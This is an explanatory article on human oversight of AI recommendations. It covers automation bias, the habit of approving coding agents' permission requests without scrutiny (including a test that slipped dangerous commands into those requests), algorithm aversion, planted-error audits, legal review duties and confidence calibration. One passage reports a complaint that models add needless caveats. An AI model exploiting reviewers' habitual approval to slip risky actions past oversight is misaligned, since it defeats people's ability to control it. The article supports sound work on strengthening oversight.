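Accurate systems produce more automation bias. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who handles 20 recommendations a day from a model that is wrong 1% of the time will meet about one error a week. Almost every check finds nothing, so a reviewer who gradually stops checking will notice no difference for days. As the first section explained, a better model needs a more discriminating reviewer, but it also gives that reviewer less practice at spotting errors and less reason to look for them.

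The effort needed to correct a recommendation also affects whether reviewers do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in a labelling task and were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra work. Many review screens discourage overrides in this way, because reviewers can accept a recommendation with one click but must fill in a form to override it.

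The evidence that time pressure makes reviewers accept wrong recommendations more often is weaker than one might expect. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, a time limit did not make automation bias more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger because the pathologists moved their estimates further towards the AI's. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. With the chatbot available, these participants solved far fewer puzzles than people without a limit (38.9% against 51.9%), but when they consulted it, they accepted its wrong answers about as often (72% against 75%). Rushed reviewers do worse, but giving them more time may not by itself make them more suspicious of the AI.

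**Approval by habit.** Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests are harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do read some of what they are asked to approve.

Anthropic also commissioned a test in which researchers replaced the text of one permission request, partway through a coding session, with a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. They were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic was also arguing for its own automated check, which blocked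 89% of the same commands. Low stakes are less likely to explain the drop within sessions, because they applied to early and late requests alike.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a similar shift over months. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Reviewers approved 27.9% of these changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes to the same projects fell over the period.

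Yu and colleagues favour habit as the explanation, but they had no measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during those months. Better code would get more approvals and fewer comments. Approval tracked each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is some evidence that better code isn't the full explanation. But experience and date are hard to separate, because every reviewer gains experience as time passes.

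*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to get on with the work, so developers of agents should be careful about what they infer from it. An agent that learns from past approvals which permissions to stop requesting could stop asking about actions that a user approved only because they were tired.

A reviewer may also follow a recommendation because it offers protection from blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges could already see an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation: no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation stayed the same, so Albright could compare cases just below the high-risk cut-off, which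 now carried the lenient recommendation, with cases just above it, before and after the change.

Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Part of the rise came from judges who had previously ignored the risk level and now had to consider it. Excluding that part, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Leniency also rose, by about 15 percentage points, for defendants with minor charges and no risk factors, whose low risk judges could see without an algorithm.

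Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed the consequences of a mistake for the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it, but one who departed from it takes the blame alone. The results are consistent with this explanation, but they aren't direct evidence of judges' motives, and they don't show that the lenient decisions were mistakes. The influence may also fade. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Stevenson found in 2018 that Kentucky judges adjusted to the tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

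### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Rejecting a correct recommendation can do as much harm as accepting a wrong one. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

In the best-known experiments on this error, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they have also seen a person make larger ones. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by the same three researchers, gives a possible reason. People tend to think that algorithms are more consistent, but that humans are better at learning from mistakes and spotting exceptions. A visible error then looks like proof that the algorithm can't handle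 the case in hand, so the person wants to step in.

Their follow-up tested whether people are more willing to use an algorithm when they can change its forecasts. The 288 participants predicted how students had ranked in a maths test, the same task that Sele and Chugunova later used, and learned that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unchanged ones, 32% chose the model's. The share was 76% when they could move each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule up to 10 of the 20.

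The participants who could make changes were also more accurate because more of them used the model, a gain that was not possible in Sele and Chugunova's design. A later experiment in the same series found that people were just as willing to use the model when they could adjust it only slightly, and another found that limited adjustment led to better forecasts over time than unlimited adjustment.

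Logg and colleagues reported the opposite attitude in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), they found that people were more likely to follow identical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

The two findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants chose between an algorithm and themselves. In the comparison Logg and colleagues describe, both sources of advice are outsiders. Someone can trust a model more than a colleague and still trust their own judgement more than either. In Kahn and colleagues' aircraft task, cadets changed their answer after 6.5% of recommendations from an AI and 6.1% of those from a human analyst. What looks like distrust of algorithms may often be attachment to one's first answer. (Kahn and colleagues also report that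 both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of trials. Their totals suggest that this includes trials where the participant already agreed with the advice, so it is a poor measure of aversion.)

Aversion to algorithms is stronger in subjective or emotional tasks and in high-risk decisions that raise ethical concerns, according to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025). It is also often stronger among experts in the field, according to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*. Appreciation of algorithms is more likely when the task is a numerical estimate, the person has no special expertise and the algorithm has not yet made a visible mistake.

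An organisation can easily have some reviewers who reject too many recommendations and others who accept too many. A senior underwriter who saw the model make an absurd error last month may override it too often, while a new colleague with a long queue accepts everything. If the senior underwriter overrides 20% of recommendations and the colleague none, their average override rate of 10% looks reasonable and hides both problems.

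### Remedies

The reviewer can record a judgement before seeing the recommendation, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the methods that reduce over-reliance. This judgement also shows what the person would have decided alone, one of the three measurements described in the first section.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer doesn't always improve the final answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), had 70 US clinicians diagnose written cases with an AI built to compare its reasoning with theirs. Those who judged first scored 82% and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians with only conventional resources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored significantly higher than those who judged first,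 by 8.9 points.

The AI in this trial was highly accurate on its own, and the researchers planted no errors. Under these conditions, holding on to your first judgement does more harm than good. The trial doesn't test the situation judging first is meant for, when a reviewer faces a wrong recommendation. Judging first also doesn't always protect people from wrong advice. The pathologists and the aircraft spotters all gave their own answers before seeing the advice, and some still abandoned a right one.

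In a study by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who judged first pasted their diagnoses into the AI before it answered. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, against 3% when the AI went first. Agreement from an AI that has been given the clinician's diagnoses is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems. To get two independent judgements, an organisation has to withhold the AI's answer from the reviewer, and the reviewer's from the AI, until both are complete.

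Cutting a reviewer's load from 300 cases to 100 in an eight-hour day raises the time for each case from 96 seconds to almost five minutes. In Anthropic's test, the share of dangerous commands that testers refused fell from 17% when they were fresh to 5% later, which suggests that shorter runs of requests help, but not enough, since even fresh testers missed most of the dangerous commands. Users rejected 3% of routine requests and 39% of whole plans, which suggests a bigger gain from asking people about fewer, more meaningful things, though users may also have had more reason to object to the plans. Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers and taking a second look at long unbroken runs of approvals.

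**Planted errors.** An organisation can measure how often reviewers catch errors by inserting recommendations it knows to be wrong, and stopping them before they take effect. Airport security software similarly adds fake images of weapons to the X-rays that screeners examine. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is probably between about 46% and 74%. That is a far better estimate than one based on the few real errors that come to light.

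Planting errors may also make reviewers more alert. It makes errors less rare, and Lyell and Coiera's review linked varying accuracy to less automation bias. It also allows immediate feedback, because the organisation already knows the right answer, and feedback was one part of the intervention that doubled rejections of wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiment. These are reasons to expect a benefit in professional review, but not direct tests of it. The planted errors should resemble the model's real mistakes, since a reviewer who learns to spot obvious errors may still miss a plausible one. The organisation also has to count how many right recommendations reviewers reject, because planting errors may simply train them to reject more recommendations, whether right or wrong.

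**Accountability.** Paying people for right answers and giving them feedback worked in Shaw and Nave's experiment. Holding reviewers accountable only for overrides could do harm, because it strengthens the incentive Albright describes. If reviewers must justify every override in writing but can accept without comment, accepting is both easier and safer for them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking for a documented reason for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Reviewers can fall back on stock phrases when a reason is required, so the audit probably matters more than the form.

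**Real authority to refuse.** Reviewers at work need the authority to reject a recommendation, but authority is not enough. Many participants in these experiments followed bad advice even though they could reject it without penalty. A claims reviewer has little real authority if a manager must approve each override, or if investigating means missing a productivity target. An organisation can test this by looking at what happened to people who overrode the model: whether their decisions stood, how long the extra work took and whether it counted against them.

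Another approach is to warn reviewers which recommendations look unreliable. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 physicians, and those who received warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't.

### What the law requires of a reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

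An organisation can't avoid these rules just by having an employee sign off on automated decisions. The *SCHUFA* ruling (2023) treats a credit score as an automated decision in itself if the lender "draws strongly" on it. So if a lender's staff refuse nearly everyone with a low score, their involvement may not take the process outside Article 22. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

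The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts this test into statute. A decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act allows more automated decisions than Article 22 does, but people still have the right to get an explanation, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

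The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, says in its guidance on AI that for reviewers to have a meaningful role, they should weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. If they routinely agree with the AI and can't demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its output, the law may treat the decisions as solely automated. A 97% approval rate would not prove that the reviews were inadequate, but the organisation would need to explain it.

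Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit and policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware that they may tend towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system, which the Act calls automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

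Article 14's awareness requirement is modest. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had 20 hours of training that covered critical evaluation of AI output, and planted errors still lowered their scores. Article 14 goes further only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. For these, at least two competent people must in general separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

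Since July 1, 2026, Arizona's HB 2175 has barred health insurers from denying a claim or a request for prior authorisation on grounds of medical necessity until their medical director has individually reviewed the denial. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, including an AI. Approvals need no such review. The law thus requires human review of the decisions that would hurt the patient if they were wrong, much as the lender in the previous section might check recommended approvals more closely than refusals.

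Compliance is hard to verify from outside, because a director who signs 200 denials in a morning may still claim to have used independent judgement on each one. The law would be easier to enforce if insurers had to record how long each review took and how often the director reversed a proposed denial.

### The objection that review duties legitimise bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that call for human oversight and argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. The policies then make matters worse, because they let an agency adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm and point to the reviewer as the safeguard. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer, who had little chance of preventing it.

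Much of the evidence above supports his first claim. The testers who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands would have satisfied a rule that required only that a person approve each command. None of the laws described here sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

A duty to review gives the affected person someone to appeal to, which is a strong argument for it. A person who can present new evidence to an official with real authority benefits even if the official is poor at spotting errors unaided. The other usual argument, that a weak reviewer is better than none, depends on how often the model is right and how often reviewers reject its right and wrong answers. Reviewers who reject 20% of wrong answers and 12% of right ones, like Shaw and Nave's unpaid participants, would make decisions less accurate if the model were right 90% of the time. The endoscopists in the first section,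 who rejected 42% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, could make decisions more accurate as long as the model was right no more than about 88% of the time.

The effect of the duty also depends on what an agency would do without it. If the agency would use the algorithm anyway, removing the reviewer leaves the flaw in place and takes away a chance to correct it. If the promise of human oversight makes the algorithm acceptable to legislators or the public, the duty helps put a flawed system into use. Green's proposal addresses both cases by requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that any planned oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to approve it. The agency would then have to test its reviewers on known errors first, and drop the claim of human oversight if they failed.

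## Checking the data and whether the model fits the case

A reviewer with enough time, motivation and authority still has to work out whether a particular recommendation is wrong. Five checks can help, starting with the facts the model received, then whether the model suits the case, and finally the answer itself. The facts come first because a recommendation based on someone else's income needs recalculating however good the model is.

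### 1. Are the inputs right, complete and current?

The reviewer compares the inputs with the original documents and asks whether they would enter the same figures today. Suppose a lender's model recommends refusing a bakery with monthly sales of 4,000, but the bank statements show 40,000. Someone may have dropped a zero, or the figure may have been right before the bakery opened its shop. Either way, the reviewer should correct it and run the model again. If the recommendation stays the same, the mistake made no difference to this decision.

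Missing facts are harder to spot than wrong ones, especially when software records a blank as a zero. "No earlier reports" about a family may mean that nobody has reported them, or that they moved from a county whose records the model doesn't include.

Sometimes a model lacks the same information in every case. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, Chen, Hu and Li (2022) study software that recommends prices to petrol stations. They name three situations in which a station manager should doubt the recommended price: the software lacks competitors' prices, it assumes the wrong relationship between price and demand, or its data contain errors.

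A simple version of their model shows why missing competitor prices matter. Suppose a station sells 9 − 2p + r thousand gallons a day, where p is its own price in dollars and r is the price across the road. If the two stations have always charged the same price, sales appear to follow 9 − p. Software that has only the station's own prices will estimate that a $1 increase loses 1,000 gallons a day. If the station raises its price by $1 and the other station doesn't, it will lose 2,000.

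The software therefore recommends $4.50, which would bring in the most revenue if sales did follow 9 − p. With the competitor at $3.00, the station would sell 3,000 gallons at $4.50 and take in $13,500. If it matched the competitor's price, it would sell 6,000 gallons and take in $18,000. This part of the model ignores the cost of fuel. More data of the same kind would not fix the error. In Rotman Insights Hub's *'Don't fire the humans.' Why people are still needed through AI's boom*, Chen suggests using the AI's price if it is below the market average and the market price otherwise.

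Correct inputs don't guarantee a correct recommendation, since the model may weigh them badly. The screen should show each important input with its source and date so that reviewers can check it.

### 2. Is this an out-of-range case?

An out-of-range case is unlike the cases used to build or test the model. The reviewer should ask how many similar cases the model has handled and how well it did on them. If a model was built and tested on loans of 5,000 to 200,000, there is no record of how well it works on a loan of 600,000. Unusual combinations of ordinary values are harder to notice. The model's data may include many applicants over 70 and many businesses under a year old, but very few applicants over 70 with new businesses.

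In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that marks possible polyps (growths on the bowel wall) on the doctor's screen. About 13% of the patients had inflammatory bowel disease, which can make abnormal tissue look different. The researchers warn that the AI's training images may not have covered such cases. When the AI marks nothing in one of these patients, the doctor should be less reassured than with other patients.

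People don't reliably become more careful when a case falls outside the range of the data used to train a model. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people tended to rely too much on a model in such cases. An automatic warning would help, because a reviewer may not know which cases the developers used for training.

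An out-of-range case is a reason to doubt the recommendation, but the recommendation may still be right, and the reviewer may have seen no more cases like it than the training data contained. A case that looks ordinary can also depend on a broken-leg fact, which is a rare and decisive fact that the model doesn't take into account.

### 3. Does the model predict what the decision is about?

Many models predict an easily recorded stand-in for what the organisation wants to know. The reviewer should find out exactly what the model predicts and ask whether a perfect prediction of it would settle the decision.

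De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues describe a healthcare example from Obermeyer and colleagues. Hospitals used a model's predictions of patients' future healthcare costs to choose patients with complex needs for extra care. In the US, Black patients often cost considerably less than white patients with similar needs. A model could therefore predict costs accurately and still put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black patients.

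Child-welfare hotlines have a similar problem because staff want to know whether a child is at risk, but the models often predict whether authorities will place the child in foster care. A child may be in danger at home and never enter foster care because a parent gets treatment for addiction and the danger ends. The model can give this child a low score even though a visit would help. In hotline data, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues found cases that call workers treated as high-risk but a model trained on foster placements did not.

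Even a good measure of risk doesn't show where action would help most. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 4,681 cases at a US child-protection agency. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports to investigate, and for randomly selected families they could also see a score for the chance of foster placement within two years. Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, although the agency investigated about as many families as before.

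The teams achieved this without investigating more of the high-scoring children. Their notes suggest that the score drew their attention to information it left out, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers also considered whether an investigation would help. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but the trial had no group in which the algorithm made the decisions.

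Reviewers can also use this check as an excuse to ignore the model. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much weight on the past and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decisions to match it. Their criticism may be fair, but it applies to every score the tool produces, so it can't show that a particular score is wrong. A reviewer should be able to name the fact that the stand-in leaves out and say whether it makes the risk higher or lower.

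### 4. Has the world changed since the model was built?

Even when the inputs are correct, the case is ordinary and the target is right, a model can rely on a pattern that no longer holds. The reviewer should ask what has changed since the period the data cover and whether the change affects this case. Suppose a lender built its model when interest rates were 2%, and they are now 7%. The yearly interest on a loan of 200,000 has risen from 4,000 to 14,000, so an income that used to cover the payments comfortably may no longer be enough.

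Many changes can't be seen in a single case. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis model, already in use in hospitals, that performed poorly when researchers tested it independently. Its area under the curve was 0.63, meaning that, given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, it gave the first a higher score only 63% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. Doctors can notice an obvious contradiction at the bedside, but routine use had not revealed the model's poor performance across patients.

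The organisation therefore has to compare predictions with outcomes across many cases. If the model predicts 50 defaults among 1,000 loans, 60 could be chance, but 80 almost certainly means something is wrong. This comparison won't catch recent changes when outcomes take years to arrive, as they can with loans. A sudden change in the recommendations can give an earlier warning. If the model used to refuse 30% of applicants and now refuses 45%, someone should find out whether the applicants have changed, the data feed has broken or the model has stopped fitting.

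### 5. Does the output contradict itself, its sources or a rough calculation?

The last check needs no knowledge of how the model works. A written recommendation may call a borrower's cash flow strong on one page and refuse the loan for weak cash flow on the next. It may report no late payments when the attached credit file lists two. Or it may propose repayments of 3,000 a month for a business with only 2,500 left after its other costs. The reviewer can find such errors by reading the whole recommendation, opening the sources behind its main claims and doing a little arithmetic. (Sources can also contradict each other, as a later section on a property site shows.)

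For prices and forecasts, a reviewer can set a plausible range, and should write it down before looking at the recommendation. In an example from Rotman Insights Hub, a manager believes that today's price should be 3% to 7% higher than yesterday's, and the AI recommends an increase of 10%. The manager raises the price by 7%, the top of the range.

A manager can also use past results to set the range. Chen, Hu and Li consider software that assumes demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, when the real relationship is curved. Suppose a shop has tried prices of $4, $5, $6 and $7, and $5 earned the most. The manager keeps the software's price between $4 and $6, so a recommendation of $7.50 becomes $6. In their model, this never lowers profit as long as the best price is between $4 and $6 and profit keeps falling as the price moves away from it in either direction. The shop needs to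 have tried each price for long enough, or a few lucky days could make the wrong price look best.

A range can also limit the damage from errors in the data used to build the model, which checking today's inputs won't reveal. If 5% of past sales records are 1,000 gallons too high, a standard regression will overestimate sales by about 50 gallons on average, no matter how many records it uses.

But a reviewer's range often doesn't improve the recommendations. Chen, Hu and Li find that if an algorithm becomes more accurate with more data and the manager's limit does not, the limit usually doesn't help once there is plenty of data. It can also do harm, because a manager who caps the price at $5.00 when the best price is $5.20 will override every correct recommendation. These results come from a mathematical model, so they show when a limit could help, but not how much real stations would gain.

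A recommendation outside the range is therefore a good reason to recheck the inputs. The manager may be the one with outdated information, for example if the competitor across the road has closed. Rough calculations also miss plausible errors. If the right increase is 4% and the AI recommends 6%, a range of 3% to 7% won't catch the error.

### What happened when a risk score was wrong

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see how reviewers respond to wrong scores in real cases. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied the county's child-welfare hotline, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving call workers a risk score from 1 to 20. The score combined predictions of foster placement and of another report about the child, and workers saw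 the highest score for any child in the case. If a child's placement score was 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the model had scored families as if parts of their history did not exist. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly correct, but some were far off. The researchers calculated what each score should have been and compared it with the one on the worker's screen. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate and those linked to open investigations.

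Workers took the tool into account. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the cases whose correct placement score was 18 or more, up from 58%, while the overall investigation rate stayed around 45%. But they did not follow it blindly. The table shows cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15.

| Displayed score of 11 to 15 | Cases investigated | Investigated cases accepted for services |
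|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

If workers had relied on the score alone, they would have investigated both groups at the same rate. The last column suggests that the extra investigations were worthwhile, because social workers who visited the families were far more likely to open a case when the score had understated the family's risk. Workers were as likely to investigate a high-risk case when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low as when it was high enough that closing the case required a supervisor's approval.

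Workers were less successful when the score was too high. Below the highest range of scores, they were not clearly less likely to investigate cases with overstated scores than correctly scored ones. Where the tool required a supervisor's approval to close a case, workers investigated 66% of cases overall and 57% of those that should not have had this requirement. In a follow-up with the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) accounted for differences between months, workers and types of allegation, and confirmed that workers often overrode wrong scores. However, they found slight automation bias where closing a case needed approval.

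The workers could correct the scores because they heard the allegations themselves and could open the original records. If a query turned a family's earlier reports into a zero, the worker could still read those reports in the system. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed, so they knew how to interpret the records without it.

Workers could correct a case without discovering the fault. The tool showed only a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the problem if it had also displayed its inputs. They add that a neat summary could have made detection less likely by persuading workers that they didn't need to open the records. Displayed inputs are therefore most useful when each figure links to its source.

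The study is retrospective, so it can't separate the effects of access to records, experience and the rule on supervisors' approval. A score was also classed as "wrong" if it differed from the correctly computed score, which can itself be wrong about the child. The figures on services help with this problem, but they cover only the families that workers chose to investigate.

The workers may also have paid little attention to middling scores, as Wildeman's caseworkers did. If so, some of the apparent corrections at scores between 11 and 15 could be decisions they would have made whatever middling score they saw. That can't explain all the corrections, because workers also investigated high-risk cases at about the usual rate when the displayed score was very low. But the fault erased facts that workers could easily look up, so the study is weaker evidence about errors that leave no trace in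 the records.

### Whether reviewers keep the skill

De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether call workers who started after the tool arrived would have done as well. Experienced reviewers might lose their skill without practice, and new ones might never acquire it. The best evidence on both comes from colonoscopy, where researchers can count how often doctors find growths with and without AI.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, some before the doctors began using it routinely and some after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. It treats this as a signal that needs further testing, because other changes over the same period could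 also have contributed to the drop.

Pedersen and colleagues found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

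After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but they did not keep the improvement. The results don't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

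The two studies also measured different situations. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI with other patients, while Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the AI had been removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. That would do little to help an organisation whose reviewers use AI every day and need their own judgement when it fails. Those reviewers are closer to the doctors in the study by Budzyń and colleagues.

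The evidence on people who learn with AI from the start is more limited. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later performance of six endoscopists, some trained with AI and some conventionally, and reported better quality measures for the AI-trained doctors. Differences in individual talent could easily account for the result in such a small group. None of these studies tested whether doctors could tell when the AI was wrong, which a reviewer needs to do as well as find polyps.

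Until there is better evidence, an organisation can have reviewers decide some cases from the original records without a recommendation, starting during their training. This gives them practice and helps the organisation check whether their unaided accuracy is changing. But the organisation would need about 800 unaided cases from before introducing the AI and another 800 from afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in the 2025 study. It would usually have to pool results from many reviewers, which can hide a decline in any one of them.

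## What the AI's confidence, explanations and disclosures reveal

The checks in the previous section rely on information from outside the model. Most systems also supply evidence about their own answers, such as a confidence figure, an explanation or a list of sources. This evidence is quicker to read than the original records, but a figure such as "92% confident" can be calculated in several ways, some of which reveal little about whether the answer is right.

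### A classifier's probability

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into fixed categories, such as borrowers who will repay and borrowers who will default. It calculates a score for each category and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. Developers train it on past cases with known outcomes, so a 92% probability of repayment is an estimate of how often borrowers with similar inputs repaid.

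Because the probabilities have to add up to 100%, the model can't show that a case fits neither category. Someone who applies with a stolen identity may get a 92% chance of repayment because the stolen details belong to a good customer. The model also takes its inputs as given, so for the bakery in the previous section, whose sales figure was missing a zero, the probability describes a business with sales of 4,000.

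### Testing calibration with ten cases

To test whether an AI's confidence is calibrated, a reviewer collects cases with known answers, groups them by the AI's confidence, and compares the number of right answers with the number the AI's figures imply. Suppose that an AI made ten recommendations:

| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Right answers expected | Right answers found |
|---|---|---|---|
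| 95% | 4 | 3.8 | 3 |
| 80% | 3 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 60% | 3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| All | 10 | 8.0 | 6 |

The AI's average confidence was 80% and it was right 60% of the time, so it was overconfident by 20 percentage points. Ten cases are enough to show the method but not to judge the AI, since a perfectly calibrated one would get six or fewer right about one time in ten. If the AI got 60 right out of 100 instead of the expected 80, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The organisation could then correct for the overconfidence, for example by reading 95% as 75%.

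The confidence figures in the table are too high, but they still help a reviewer choose what to check, because the AI was right three times out of four in the top group and only once out of three in the bottom one. An AI that gave 60% for all ten answers would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing. The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The AI in the table scores 0.251, slightly worse than the 0.240 for giving 60% every time, because its overconfidence raised the score slightly more than its ability to separate the answers lowered it.

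An average can also hide errors that cancel out. A model that is 20 points overconfident about new businesses and 20 points underconfident about old ones may look calibrated overall, so the test should cover each important type of case separately.

Models with the same accuracy can differ in how useful their confidence is, as GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 did in Chatrath and colleagues' audits of patient records. But that comparison doesn't show that either model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. An organisation has to test that on its own cases, and again when it changes models.

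### A language model's stated confidence

A language model writes its answer in small pieces and calculates a probability for each possible next piece. If the answer is a single word, such as "approve", developers can use that word's probability as a confidence score. In a long answer, the probabilities also reflect choices of wording. For example, the model may give "firm" and "company" equal probabilities even when the sentence's conclusion is not in doubt.

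If a user asks the model how sure it is and it writes "90%", that figure is also generated text. It may be informative, but there is no guarantee that 90% of such answers are right. The percentage can also differ from the probability the model assigns to a word in the same answer, so each needs its own calibration test.

Verbal hedges are harder to interpret. Horn (2026), in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, complains that models from OpenAI and Anthropic add caveats even when a plain yes or no would be correct. This is one user's impression, but an organisation can easily test it by comparing the AI's error rates in answers with and without caveats. If both rates are 10%, the caveats contain no information about errors.

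A good model's confidence can also fail to persuade the reviewer. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to decide whether written accounts of events such as operations and car accidents were true. Each account came with a rating from a fictitious AI, on a scale from very confident it was a lie to very confident it was true. The AI was right 89% of the time for one group and 54% of the time for the other. Participants gave their own ratings on the same scale.

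With the better AI, participants did worse than the AI alone. The area under the curve, the measure used for the sepsis model in the previous section, was 0.90 for the AI and 0.76 for the participants who saw its ratings. Given a random true account and a random lie, participants would therefore have rated the true one as more truthful 76% of the time, which is not the same as judging 76% of accounts correctly. With the weaker AI, participants scored 0.57 and the AI 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance.

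Most people are no better than chance at spotting lies, so participants had little to add to an AI that was right 89% of the time. When the AI rated an account as a lie, they moved the rating towards truthful by an average of 17 points on a 100-point scale. When it rated an account as true, they moved the rating towards a lie by only 3 points. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and are reluctant to call someone a liar.

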